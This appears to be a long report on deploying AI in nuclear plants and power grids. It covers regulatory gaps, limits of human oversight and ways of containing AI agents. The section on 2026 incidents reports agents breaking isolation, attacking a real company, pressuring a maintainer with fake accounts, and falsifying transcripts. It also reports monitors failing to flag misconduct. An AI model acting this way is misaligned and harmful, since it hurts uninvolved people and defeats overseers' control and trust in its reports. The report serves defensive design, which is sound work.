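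More guides fall under periodic testing than under any other category. Plants test and monitor equipment throughout its life, and the guides often assume that people do this work. It is also a likely place for plants to adopt AI, since software can monitor sensors continuously, while a technician checks them at intervals.

The researchers judged the guides on developing, controlling and buying safety-related software to be adequate for AI, although supplementary guidance might be needed. A month earlier, the three regulators had warned that many existing checks on conventional software may be inadequate for AI. Both can be true, because a guide can allow AI and require thorough verification even if nobody knows how to verify a neural network thoroughly enough.

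The other four categories are special computations, control-room habitability under autonomous operation, radiation safety support, and training and human factors. The regulations rarely prescribe a method of calculation. The exceptions are emergency core cooling and metal's resistance to fracture, where they call for models based on physics, so a model that only learned patterns from data would not qualify.

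"Generally sufficient" therefore means that US rules seldom forbid AI, not that an applicant would know how to satisfy them. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), NRC data scientist Matt Dennis called federal regulations fairly flexible but said that "it gets a little more nuanced" when someone has to verify that an AI is explainable enough to meet them. The agency was still working out what an applicant needs to show to prove that an AI is safe and secure enough.

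### What the NRC has done since

By September 2025, an NRC working group had considered nine ways to fill the gaps. Dennis (2025) reports in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that the group preferred five forms of guidance, from an internal desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide covering all AI. The four less desirable options included a new rulemaking, relying on standards from professional societies, and changing nothing. The group recommended that each technical area choose the form that suits it, starting with the areas where AI is closest to use. Dennis also acknowledges that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

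The NRC and two national laboratories, Argonne and Sandia, have been working through a practice case. According to the agendas in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, the project evaluates machine learning that monitors the condition of equipment, and the team presented a draft report in March 2026. The team plans to produce a research letter with options for evaluating several kinds of AI. This could be more useful to an applicant than another set of principles, but condition monitoring is a fairly easy test because the AI does not control the equipment.

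According to NRC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency also published an AI strategic plan in September 2025 and held a public workshop in September 2026. Its newer project with the French and German nuclear authorities is about how the regulators themselves use language software, for example to classify reports of events at plants. As of late 2026, the NRC does not appear to have issued a rule or regulatory guide specifically on AI in reactor control.

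The NRC's proposed overhaul of its licensing rules does not seem to change that. The agency proposed the 553-page rule on July 1, 2026, and aimed to put a final version before its commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027. None of the major measures summarized in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* is specifically about AI. The closest one concerns the calculations behind a plant's safety analysis. A licensee may currently need a license amendment just to replace an old calculation method with a better one. Under the proposal, it could make some of these changes without prior approval if it followed an NRC-approved program for checking its models and quantifying their uncertainty.

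This change might benefit an AI model used for safety calculations, but it would not allow an AI to operate a reactor. The NRC would review the process for checking models instead of every model. Even if the licensee's procedure required demanding technical tests, the NRC would be relying more on a written safeguard, because much would depend on whether the licensee followed that procedure properly.

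### Britain and the IAEA

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has focused more of its published work on how a licensee could argue that an AI is safe. It commissioned and published *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard. The study found that ONR's safety assessment principles were strong, but that the guidance beneath them needed interpretation and further reasoning before anyone could apply it meaningfully to AI.

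That guidance includes a "two-legged" approach to computer-based safety systems. The licensee has to show "production excellence", meaning that the developers worked to a high standard at every stage. It also needs "independent confidence-building measures", in which people outside the development team examine the finished product. With conventional software, reviewers can trace each requirement through the design to the code. Training a neural network produces no such record, so it is harder to show that the developers' good work led to the right behavior.

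In 2023 ONR and CINIF, an industry research body, funded a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which participants could explore possible uses of AI before seeking approval for a real one. Adelard wrote example safety, security and environmental cases for the trial systems to find out which parts were hardest to justify. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given place. Writing one for a trial system can reveal gaps in the evidence, and finding them then costs much less than finding them during a license application.

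ONR's most recent commissioned work, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), is cautious about AI on its own and more hopeful about the systems around it. A basic difficulty, according to the report, is that developers often cannot specify exactly what an AI should do. Without a specification, it is hard to analyze what could go wrong or to know what a test result proves. Adelard therefore recommends examining the whole system, including its people and other equipment, before the AI component. The report also covers automatic monitors that can limit what an AI does.

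Adelard argue that if an AI continues to learn during operation, a licensee would have to show that every possible change in its behavior is safe, which they consider infeasible in most cases. This objection would apply to the hypothetical battery controller if it adjusted itself every night. A utility could avoid the problem by freezing the controller and treating each retrained version as a new product, but the controller would then adapt more slowly when the grid changes.

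In September 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body for nuclear cooperation, published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* to help the industry move AI from research into working plants. The technical report covers data, maintenance and business value as well as risk assessment, explainability and preparation by regulators. It is separate from the agency's safety standards, and its recommendations are experts' opinions rather than a consensus of member states. A plant operator could use it to plan a project but would still have to satisfy the national regulator.

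### Is it only because the consequences are larger?

The obvious explanation is that a reactor accident can be much worse than a mistake by a battery controller. The four regions and the ranking of safety functions both reflect this difference. Recent US proposals for small reactors provide a rough test, because the regulator is the same but the hazard is smaller. If nuclear regulators ask for more because accidents could be worse, they should ask for less from these reactors.

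The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a rule proposed in May, would scale safety and security requirements to the potential hazard. A company could design its own program for drug testing and worker fatigue if no credible mistake by an operator or maintenance worker could take the reactor past a set safety criterion. The NRC also invited comments on remote and autonomous operation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. In slides on an earlier draft rule for advanced reactors, the NRC described lighter staffing, and possibly autonomous operation, for plants that stay safe without any human action.

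It is not a clean test, because the White House had ordered the NRC to speed up licensing, so some of the relaxation may reflect political pressure more than physical risk. The severity of the consequences also doesn't explain why grid companies have no comparable duty to demonstrate safety, since a large blackout can be a catastrophe too. More than 200 people died in the February 2021 winter storm in Texas, many of them in homes without power. Part of the reason may be that a single grid device rarely causes a disaster, whereas the failure of one reactor's protection system might. That argument is weaker if the same AI runs hundreds of devices.

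Licensing tradition explains some of the remaining difference. A nuclear plant needs permission before it operates and before it makes certain later changes, so the regulator can ask for evidence while it can still refuse. NERC's regional organizations mostly audit companies that are already operating. The proposed microreactor rule would shorten the wait, making an operating license possible within 6 to 12 months of the NRC accepting an application, but the company would still need the license. The amount of evidence required therefore seems to depend on the hazard, and the licensing system is why companies must produce it in advance.

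The nuclear industry was also suspicious of software long before today's AI. When plants began to replace analog controls with digital ones, engineers worried about *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent systems. Four copies of a program offer little protection against a bug they all share. Benner and Arndt recount that NRC staff recommended treating such a failure as unlikely but possible, and requiring plants to have a way to cope with it. The commissioners allowed plants to analyze it as an event beyond those they are primarily designed for, but the question of how plants would cope remained. A licensee that installed the same neural network in four protection channels would face the same question the NRC was asking in the 1990s.

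Another possible reason is that a nuclear site has a single accountable licensee. The three regulators suggest relying on the whole system because nobody can quantify the AI's failure rate, and this requires someone who controls the whole system. A nuclear licensee can choose the AI, the conventional barrier around it and the crew's training, and can defend them all in one argument. On a grid, different companies may own a battery, write its software, aggregate it with other batteries, and balance supply and demand. Each can have good evidence about its own part even if nobody has shown that the combination is safe.

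Having one accountable company is probably the weakest of the three explanations. A gas-fired power station may also have a single owner, but that owner doesn't need a regulator to agree that its control software is safe before starting the turbine. Single ownership makes it easier to demand a complete safety argument, but it doesn't explain why regulators demand one. A utility that owns the battery, its controller and the substation could write such an argument voluntarily. If it bought the same service from a hundred customers' batteries, it would first need contracts that gave it access to their designs, test results and settings.

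## Can operators catch an AI's mistakes in time?

Most of the rules rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system, and CISA and its partners advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a human in the loop. A person can catch and correct these mistakes only if they have enough time to act, enough information to see that something is wrong, enough skill to know what to do instead, and both the authority and the willingness to refuse the AI's advice.

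If one of these is missing, the person's approval may be little more than a formality. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) call this a "veneer of human oversight" on a process that is really automated. They accept that a human in the loop can work, but only if someone designs the system for human oversight and can give a substantive argument that the oversight works.

### Time

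On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. AI did not cause it. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes it to several factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. The blackout is still a good test of human reaction time because investigators established the sequence of events to the second. The times in the table come from the ENTSO-E Expert Panel's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

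| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency is falling and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

The whole sequence took 24 seconds. An operator who needed 20 seconds to understand the first loss would have had 4 seconds left to act.

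Voltage was too high, and Spain has shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage when connected. They could have helped, but operators switch them manually. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Automatic schemes disconnected customers, as designed, but that could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage.

Operators had more time earlier in the day. Voltage began to vary significantly at 10:30, two hours before the collapse, and operators damped the oscillations that followed, although their measures also raised the voltage. At that stage they could still affect how fragile the grid was, but they could not save it once the cascade had begun.

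*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to work out how long a person has to check an AI's recommendation. Every action has a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself at 14:20, and a power plant needs 12 minutes to change its output enough to prevent this. The last time to decide is 14:08, so if an AI recommends the change at 14:05, the operator has three minutes to check it.

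Many grid decisions allow at least that long. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) reports that transmission operators must assess the state of the grid every 30 minutes and in practice do so every five. They have 15 minutes to correct the most serious limit violations, those that could lead to cascading outages. A person could check an AI's advice in that time if the AI doesn't use up most of it.

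### Information

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes how control room operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had plenty of time to act on August 14, 2003, but did not know they needed to. The utility's failing lines set off a blackout across much of the northeastern United States and Ontario.

Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled. The operators stopped getting alarms, and the company had no second alarm to warn them that the first had failed. At 14:41 the main server failed and passed the stalled program to its backup, which failed 13 minutes later. The computers paged the IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed everything. The alarms were still frozen, but the IT staff did not ask the operators about them.

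Between 15:05 and 15:41, three 345-kilovolt lines hit overgrown trees and disconnected. Neighboring organizations kept phoning with clues, but when one reported that a shared line had briefly opened, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant because nothing on FirstEnergy's own system confirmed it. The control room did not tell the IT staff about the alarm problem until 15:42. The cascade began at about 16:06, almost two hours after the last valid alarm.

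FirstEnergy's computers collected mostly valid data throughout. The operators could have found the missing lines by searching their screens, but they had no reason to, because the absence of alarms usually meant that all was well. They also had the authority to disconnect customers, which by then was the only measure that would have relieved the overloaded lines enough. They didn't use it because they didn't know how serious the situation was.

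A second organization, the regional coordinator MISO, was supposed to be watching the grid with a computer model that normally ran every five minutes. While fixing a fault in the model, an analyst turned off its automatic schedule, forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. MISO's early-warning tools were effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04.

An AI that condenses 1,000 alarms into a few lines would in effect be a new alarm system, and it could fail in the same way. If it leaves out the alarm that matters, the operator sees a short, reassuring summary. A regular "still running" signal would let the operator detect that the AI had stopped, but not that its summary was wrong. To catch a wrong summary, the operator needs a separate screen that shows the most important raw alarms and that the AI can't filter.

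Tao ran experiments comparing paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants. With more automation, operators performed better and had a lighter mental workload but were less aware of the state of the plant, which is a good trade as long as the automation is right.

### Skill

Many US grid operators started out on line crews, in substations or running reactors on naval vessels. Anderson and colleagues explain that experienced operators usually recognize a pattern from earlier events and think of one likely response, rather than comparing a list of options. They imagine its effect and then often check it in a computer simulation. If the response looks inadequate, they try another.

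Much of an operator's skill consists of remembered cases. If an AI handles most routine problems, experienced operators will learn fewer new cases, and new operators may never learn enough of them. Both groups would be weakest in unusual conditions, when the AI is also most likely to be wrong.

It seems plausible that operators who only monitor an AI lose the skill to intervene, but the evidence is thinner than confident warnings about "deskilling" suggest. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), of the Halden research project in Norway, asks whether nuclear operators could still intervene after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored could intervene at all. Bye leaves both questions open and gives no measurements.

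Aviation offers some indirect evidence. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review by a researcher at the Breakthrough Institute, cites research in which more automation improved flying and reduced workload but made pilots less vigilant about their primary instruments. On the separate question of skill, Stein discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disengaged after ice blocked the speed sensors and the crew did not perform the manual recovery they needed. Stein treats the crash as an example of how fragile skills can become under automation, but warns against reducing it to a single cause.

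A utility can't tell from any of this how quickly its own staff would lose skill. It could find out by giving operators the same simulated emergencies every few months with the AI switched off, and recording how long they take and what they miss. It would have to run the first round before installing the AI to have a baseline.

### Willingness to refuse

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. Stein distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. FirstEnergy's operators made something close to an error of omission, although they didn't know that their alarms had failed.

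*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios…* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the most relevant experiment, in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, used a simulated control room to deal with equipment failures in a simulated formaldehyde plant. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports that the same experiment had four groups of 23, one of which had an AI that suggested what to do.

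Many people in that group ignored the AI and followed the ordinary on-screen procedures. Some turned to it only when they realized they didn't have time to work through a procedure properly. Amazu and colleagues report these as observations, without an effect size. The pattern is still worrying for human oversight, because these participants began to trust the AI when they had the least time to check it.

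Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a larger experiment on the effects of wrong AI advice, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each rated their concern about ten hospital patients from 0 to 10. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100% on the researchers' measure. Showing some participants notes on the relevant patient data made little difference, even though the data did not support the wrong predictions.

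Pathologists were less easily misled in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct answers more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

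There is also good evidence that people don't always defer to AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did work resembling their real jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets and members of the public were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

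Operators therefore won't always give in to the AI. But to be an effective check, they need to accept good advice as well as reject bad advice, and people often find it hard to tell the two apart. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

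Suppose an operator did equally well with a switching assistant that got 10 steps wrong in every 1,000. The operator would stop four or five of the wrong steps and let the rest through. They would also reject about 99 correct steps, so roughly 96% of their refusals would be mistaken, and they would probably start to refuse less often. A real operator should do better, since it is easier to tell whether a breaker is open than whether a teacher is good. But the rarer the AI's errors, the larger the share of refusals that will be false alarms.

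Organizations can also make it harder for operators to refuse. Stein describes two incidents in Iraq in 2003 in which US Patriot missile crews trusted the system's classification of approaching aircraft and fired on friendly planes, killing three people. A later analysis placed much of the blame on training that had not emphasized independent checks. An operator who has to explain every refusal to a manager, but no approvals, is under similar pressure to agree.

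### Which designs help?

The obvious remedy is to have people decide on their own answer before they see the AI's. The pathologists and the participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* did this, but neither experiment compared this order with showing the AI's advice first, so neither shows how much it helps. The pathologists' 7% shows that it doesn't fully prevent the problem, and is close to the 6% to 11% that Stein reports from other medical studies of people who dropped a correct answer after seeing automated advice.

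Having operators give their own answer before they see the AI's still has a practical advantage over an approval button, because it leaves a record that a supervisor can check. If an operator's answers always match the AI's, the supervisor can ask whether the operator is really working them out.

Explanations of an AI's output help people catch its mistakes less than their popularity suggests. Stein cites a study of US clinicians in which accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points and deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations added, the biased AI still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

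*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explaining an AI's advice and breaking it into parts, one for each type of input, led people to follow the advice more often but did not make them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, following it more often raised "appropriate reliance", the share of trials in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, from 61.8% to 66.9%. Accepting all the advice would have scored 75%, so the human check made the results worse. A utility that chose a display because of a score like this could end up with operators who miss more of the rare, dangerous errors.

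Training seems more promising if it includes real failures. Stein reports that pilots' automation bias falls more when they practice with automation that is made to fail than when instructors only warn them that it can. People who felt personally responsible for the outcome also made fewer errors of both kinds, but merely having to follow a procedure did not give the same protection. Adding a second person may not help much, since teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag.

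The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Rejecting a step should therefore take no more clicks than approving it.

Grid operators already have one of the best aids, a physics-based simulation that does not depend on the AI. If the AI proposes opening a line, the operator can simulate the grid without that line and see whether another one overloads. This check is much stronger than rereading the AI's reasons, but it fails if both tools use the same wrong data. MISO's model could not produce a valid result for part of that afternoon in 2003 because it treated a disconnected line as still in service.

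Operators therefore have a reasonable chance of catching an AI's mistakes when decisions are slow, they can check the output independently, and they regularly practice without the AI. Slow decisions alone aren't enough. Stein warns that in work that takes months, reviewers can get used to an AI that is nearly always right and gradually stop looking at the evidence themselves.

### Which of the four uses could a person supervise?

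A person could supervise the load-forecasting tool effectively. Planners have hours to compare its figures with a conventional forecast, the weather report and demand on similar days, and they can correct the schedule as the day goes on. The main risk is an extreme day when every forecast is wrong in the same direction.

Operators can supervise the **switching assistant** on a quiet day. A planned repair can usually wait, so the operator can write out the steps first and then compare them with the assistant's. But this saves hardly any work. The utility would be using the AI as a second check on the operator, which is probably its safest use but may not be why the utility bought it. If managers expect faster switching, operators will be under pressure to read the AI's steps without writing their own. On a storm night with several crews waiting, the operator might not have time for a real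 check.

The battery controller would issue a command every four seconds, or 900 an hour, which is too many for a person to check individually. A person can still supervise its general behavior. A full battery discharging at 5 MW takes an hour and 48 minutes to fall from 10 MWh to its 1 MWh limit, so an operator with an independent charge reading and a working alarm could stop it in time. The operator could not stop it from charging at the wrong moment. That hardly matters with one battery, but a hundred batteries under the same AI could all charge at the wrong moment before anyone had read the first alarm.

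Engineers can supervise the neural-network relay only between faults, by studying its recordings and taking it out of service if it is getting worse. Manheim and Homewood would call this oversight rather than control, since it can prevent the next mistake but not the current one. Anything that stops a wrong trip has to be working before the fault occurs.

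## Do instructions and access rules restrain AI agents?

Instructions and access rules make an AI agent less likely to do harm, but in tests during 2026 some agents ignored instructions and others got past barriers meant to contain them. An *agent* is a language model that can use tools. It plans a series of steps, runs software, reads the result and chooses the next step, often for hours with nobody checking. A utility that connects an agent to its control systems needs to know which limits would hold even if the agent tried to break them.

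The worst that the hypothetical battery controller could do is easier to work out, because its only output is a set point between 5 MW of charging and 5 MW of discharging. If the utility turned the switching assistant into an agent that reads repair requests, looks up which breakers are open, runs simulations and loads its steps into the switching software, the agent could do anything that its account and network connection allow, in any order. If one method failed, it might try another that nobody had anticipated. An engineer would therefore have to work out the worst that any user could do with that account.

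### Instruction, recorded permission and enforced permission

If the utility wants the agent never to open a breaker without an operator's approval, the easiest safeguard is an *instruction* in the text that the model reads before each job. But the model may misread the instruction, give more weight to finishing the job, or follow a prompt injection that an attacker has hidden in a repair request.

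The utility could also write in its access policy that the agent's account may read breaker positions but not change them. Staff and auditors can check this *recorded permission* to see what the account should allow. But if the administrator copied an operator's rights when setting up the account, the agent can still open the breaker.

With an *enforced permission*, equipment that the agent can't alter blocks the command. For example, the switching server might accept a command only with a code that a separate device on the operator's desk produces when the operator presses a button. Without the code, the breaker stays closed. An enforced permission is the only one of these limits that holds whatever the model does, provided engineers have built and configured it correctly. A forgotten maintenance connection that reaches the breaker by another route would defeat it.

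An access list looks the same whether or not any equipment enforces it. A technician can check for enforcement by logging in as the agent on a test system and trying a command the list forbids.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models.

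Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. Agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined it anyway. The agents also shared software that, as METR understands it, nobody had designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated from each other but did not enforce that isolation in the shared software.

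That same month, in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so the model had no network barrier to get past.

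During the test, the model had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. It attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions, although when asked directly it increasingly answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

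The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. The explicit ban greatly reduced attacks, whereas information about the target had not. With so few samples, the true attack rate under the ban could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A ban might work better in the operator's own instructions, where limits usually appear, than in a summary of earlier work.

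Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this is partly because it recognized more often than the others that it might be in a test, which makes its result weaker evidence of how it would behave in real work.

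Barriers can also fail because someone sets them up wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed one of the four cases, because it left out a set of runs that also turned out to have internet access. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer.

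### What the tests imply for a utility

None of these results measures how likely a switching assistant is to misbehave, and the rate of 9 in 43 could be far too high for a control room. The models were doing hacking exercises with some of their usual safeguards off. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left AISI's tasks with no apparent solution, and that AISI had not told the models to avoid social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people. A utility would give its agent ordinary work and clearer limits, and would probably leave the vendor's safeguards on.

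An agent in a control room could still receive an impossible task. Suppose a crew needs a line grounded by noon, but a stuck switch means no permitted order of steps will ground it. The agent should stop and report the problem. The July incidents give some reason to worry that it would look for a way around the rules instead, particularly if its developer had trained it to finish tasks.

The tests also suggest that a utility shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of its work. In the runs where models attacked, Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11% to 57%, depending on the model. They also cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate, earlier incident involving Mythos 5. Anthropic's automated monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behavior, because the model's faulty reasoning would have justified its actions. METR found that agents had falsified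 small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. AISI discovered its own incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*.

A utility can apply the same lesson by recording the agent's commands and network traffic on equipment that the agent can't write to. It can also adopt AISI's (2026) standard that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". This standard seems at least as appropriate for a network that controls breakers.

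### Keeping the agent away from the equipment

An AI agent is safest when it doesn't need to connect to the control network. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners favors sending data out of operational technology systems over giving AI lasting access to them. For example, a computer inside the control network can copy loads, voltages and breaker positions to an outside database, perhaps every few seconds, and the AI reads the copy. A firewall can then block every attempt by the AI to connect to the control network.

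However, someone can get a firewall's settings wrong. A *one-way link*, also called a data diode, depends much less on settings. A typical design is an optical fiber with a light transmitter on the control network's side and only a receiver on the other. Software on the outside can't send anything back along that fiber because that end has no transmitter. But the sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived, so it has to repeat the data or add error-correcting codes, and somebody on the outside has to watch for gaps.

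The load-forecasting tool would lose almost nothing under this arrangement, because its results go to planners. The switching assistant could also work from outside, showing its steps on a separate screen for the operator to enter into the switching software. This is slower, but the agent can't operate a breaker itself. It can still mislead the operator, who may copy a wrong step. Mythos 5 pressured a maintainer without any control over the maintainer's project, and an agent with no access to equipment could influence an operator too.

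The battery controller can't work from behind an outward one-way link, because its job is to send commands. The utility could instead run it inside the control network, with no internet connection, and configure the network to carry only one kind of message from it, a set point for that battery. A separate barrier would have to check that each set point is safe. The vendor will sometimes need to deliver a new version. If it has no standing inbound access, staff either open a temporary connection for that update and close it afterwards, or carry in a file that they have tested. The technical barrier therefore depends, during each update, on people following a written procedure.

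Any AI that has access should also have its own account, shared with no person or other AI. If an AI opened a breaker using an operator's login, the log would show that the operator had opened it, and shutting out the AI would also shut out the operator. The FBI's December 5 public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that allow only a specific task. This would limit what a thief could do with a stolen credential, and for how long.

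These measures need testing after every change to the network, because Anthropic's incidents began with a connection that was not supposed to exist. A technician can test them by trying to reach the internet from the agent's computer, and then the breakers from the agent's account.

### Attackers who use AI

A utility that keeps AI out of its control room may still face attackers who use AI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168.

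Zero Energy represents the office network of a fictional company doing commercial research, not a power plant as its name might suggest (Faisal, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, 2026). The models' cyber safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test shows that breaking into a well-secured office network can now be cheap, but an attacker would still have to get from there to the control network.

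Cooling Tower, an earlier AISI exercise, is closer to a utility's situation because it simulates an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Public versions of these models have imperfect safeguards. OpenAI report that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can also use open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. AISI found that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open model could match the Zero Energy result in the first half of 2027. However, AISI caution that the measurement does not predict whether open models will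 repeat the latest jumps in ability.

The FBI warns that attackers have used AI in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October 2026. It counts government and law enforcement among these sectors, and the activity it describes targets logins, cloud services and web interfaces rather than breakers or turbines. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some at critical infrastructure organizations.

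The FBI says an organization must ensure that any internal AI system that reads untrusted outside material, such as emails or invoices, is "architecturally barred" from changing settings without human validation. This amounts to an enforced permission, and it would cover a switching agent that reads contractors' repair requests. The FBI also recommends automating the first response to an attack, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected computers. A utility has to automate isolation carefully, because isolating the wrong computer could leave operators without alarms, as FirstEnergy's were in 2003.

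Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more reassuring about the attacks so far. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September, but that none exploited a new weakness. Good ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks were easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. A utility that already separates its networks, limits what it exposes to the internet and removes old credentials may therefore need few new defenses against attacks of this kind.

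That assessment dates from November 24 and describes attacks that had already happened. A week later, after the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Its advice was still fairly ordinary. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it told IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security patches within hours. Patching that quickly is difficult for a power plant, where a computer that controls a turbine may not be safe to update until a planned shutdown. Until then, the plant depends on network separation to keep attackers away from the flaw.

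## How much can testing show?

If operators can't catch every mistake and the AI doesn't always follow instructions, a utility needs to know how often the AI will make a dangerous mistake. Testing can show that such mistakes are uncommon, but where they must be extremely rare, no practical amount of testing is enough by itself. Every change to the AI also weakens the evidence the utility has already collected.

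### Five stages of testing

Engineers usually test in stages that come gradually closer to real operation.

Engineers can test an AI on historical data by giving it recorded measurements and comparing its output with what happened. Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality* describes a test of this kind for an AI model that speeds up grid calculations. The test used a year of operating data from Hydro-Québec's transmission network, which has 1,200 buses, or connection points. Such tests are cheap and the data are real, but a year of data covers only one winter. Recorded data also don't change in response to the AI's actions. If the hypothetical battery controller had charged the battery last Tuesday afternoon, the grid's frequency afterwards would have been slightly different from the one recorded.

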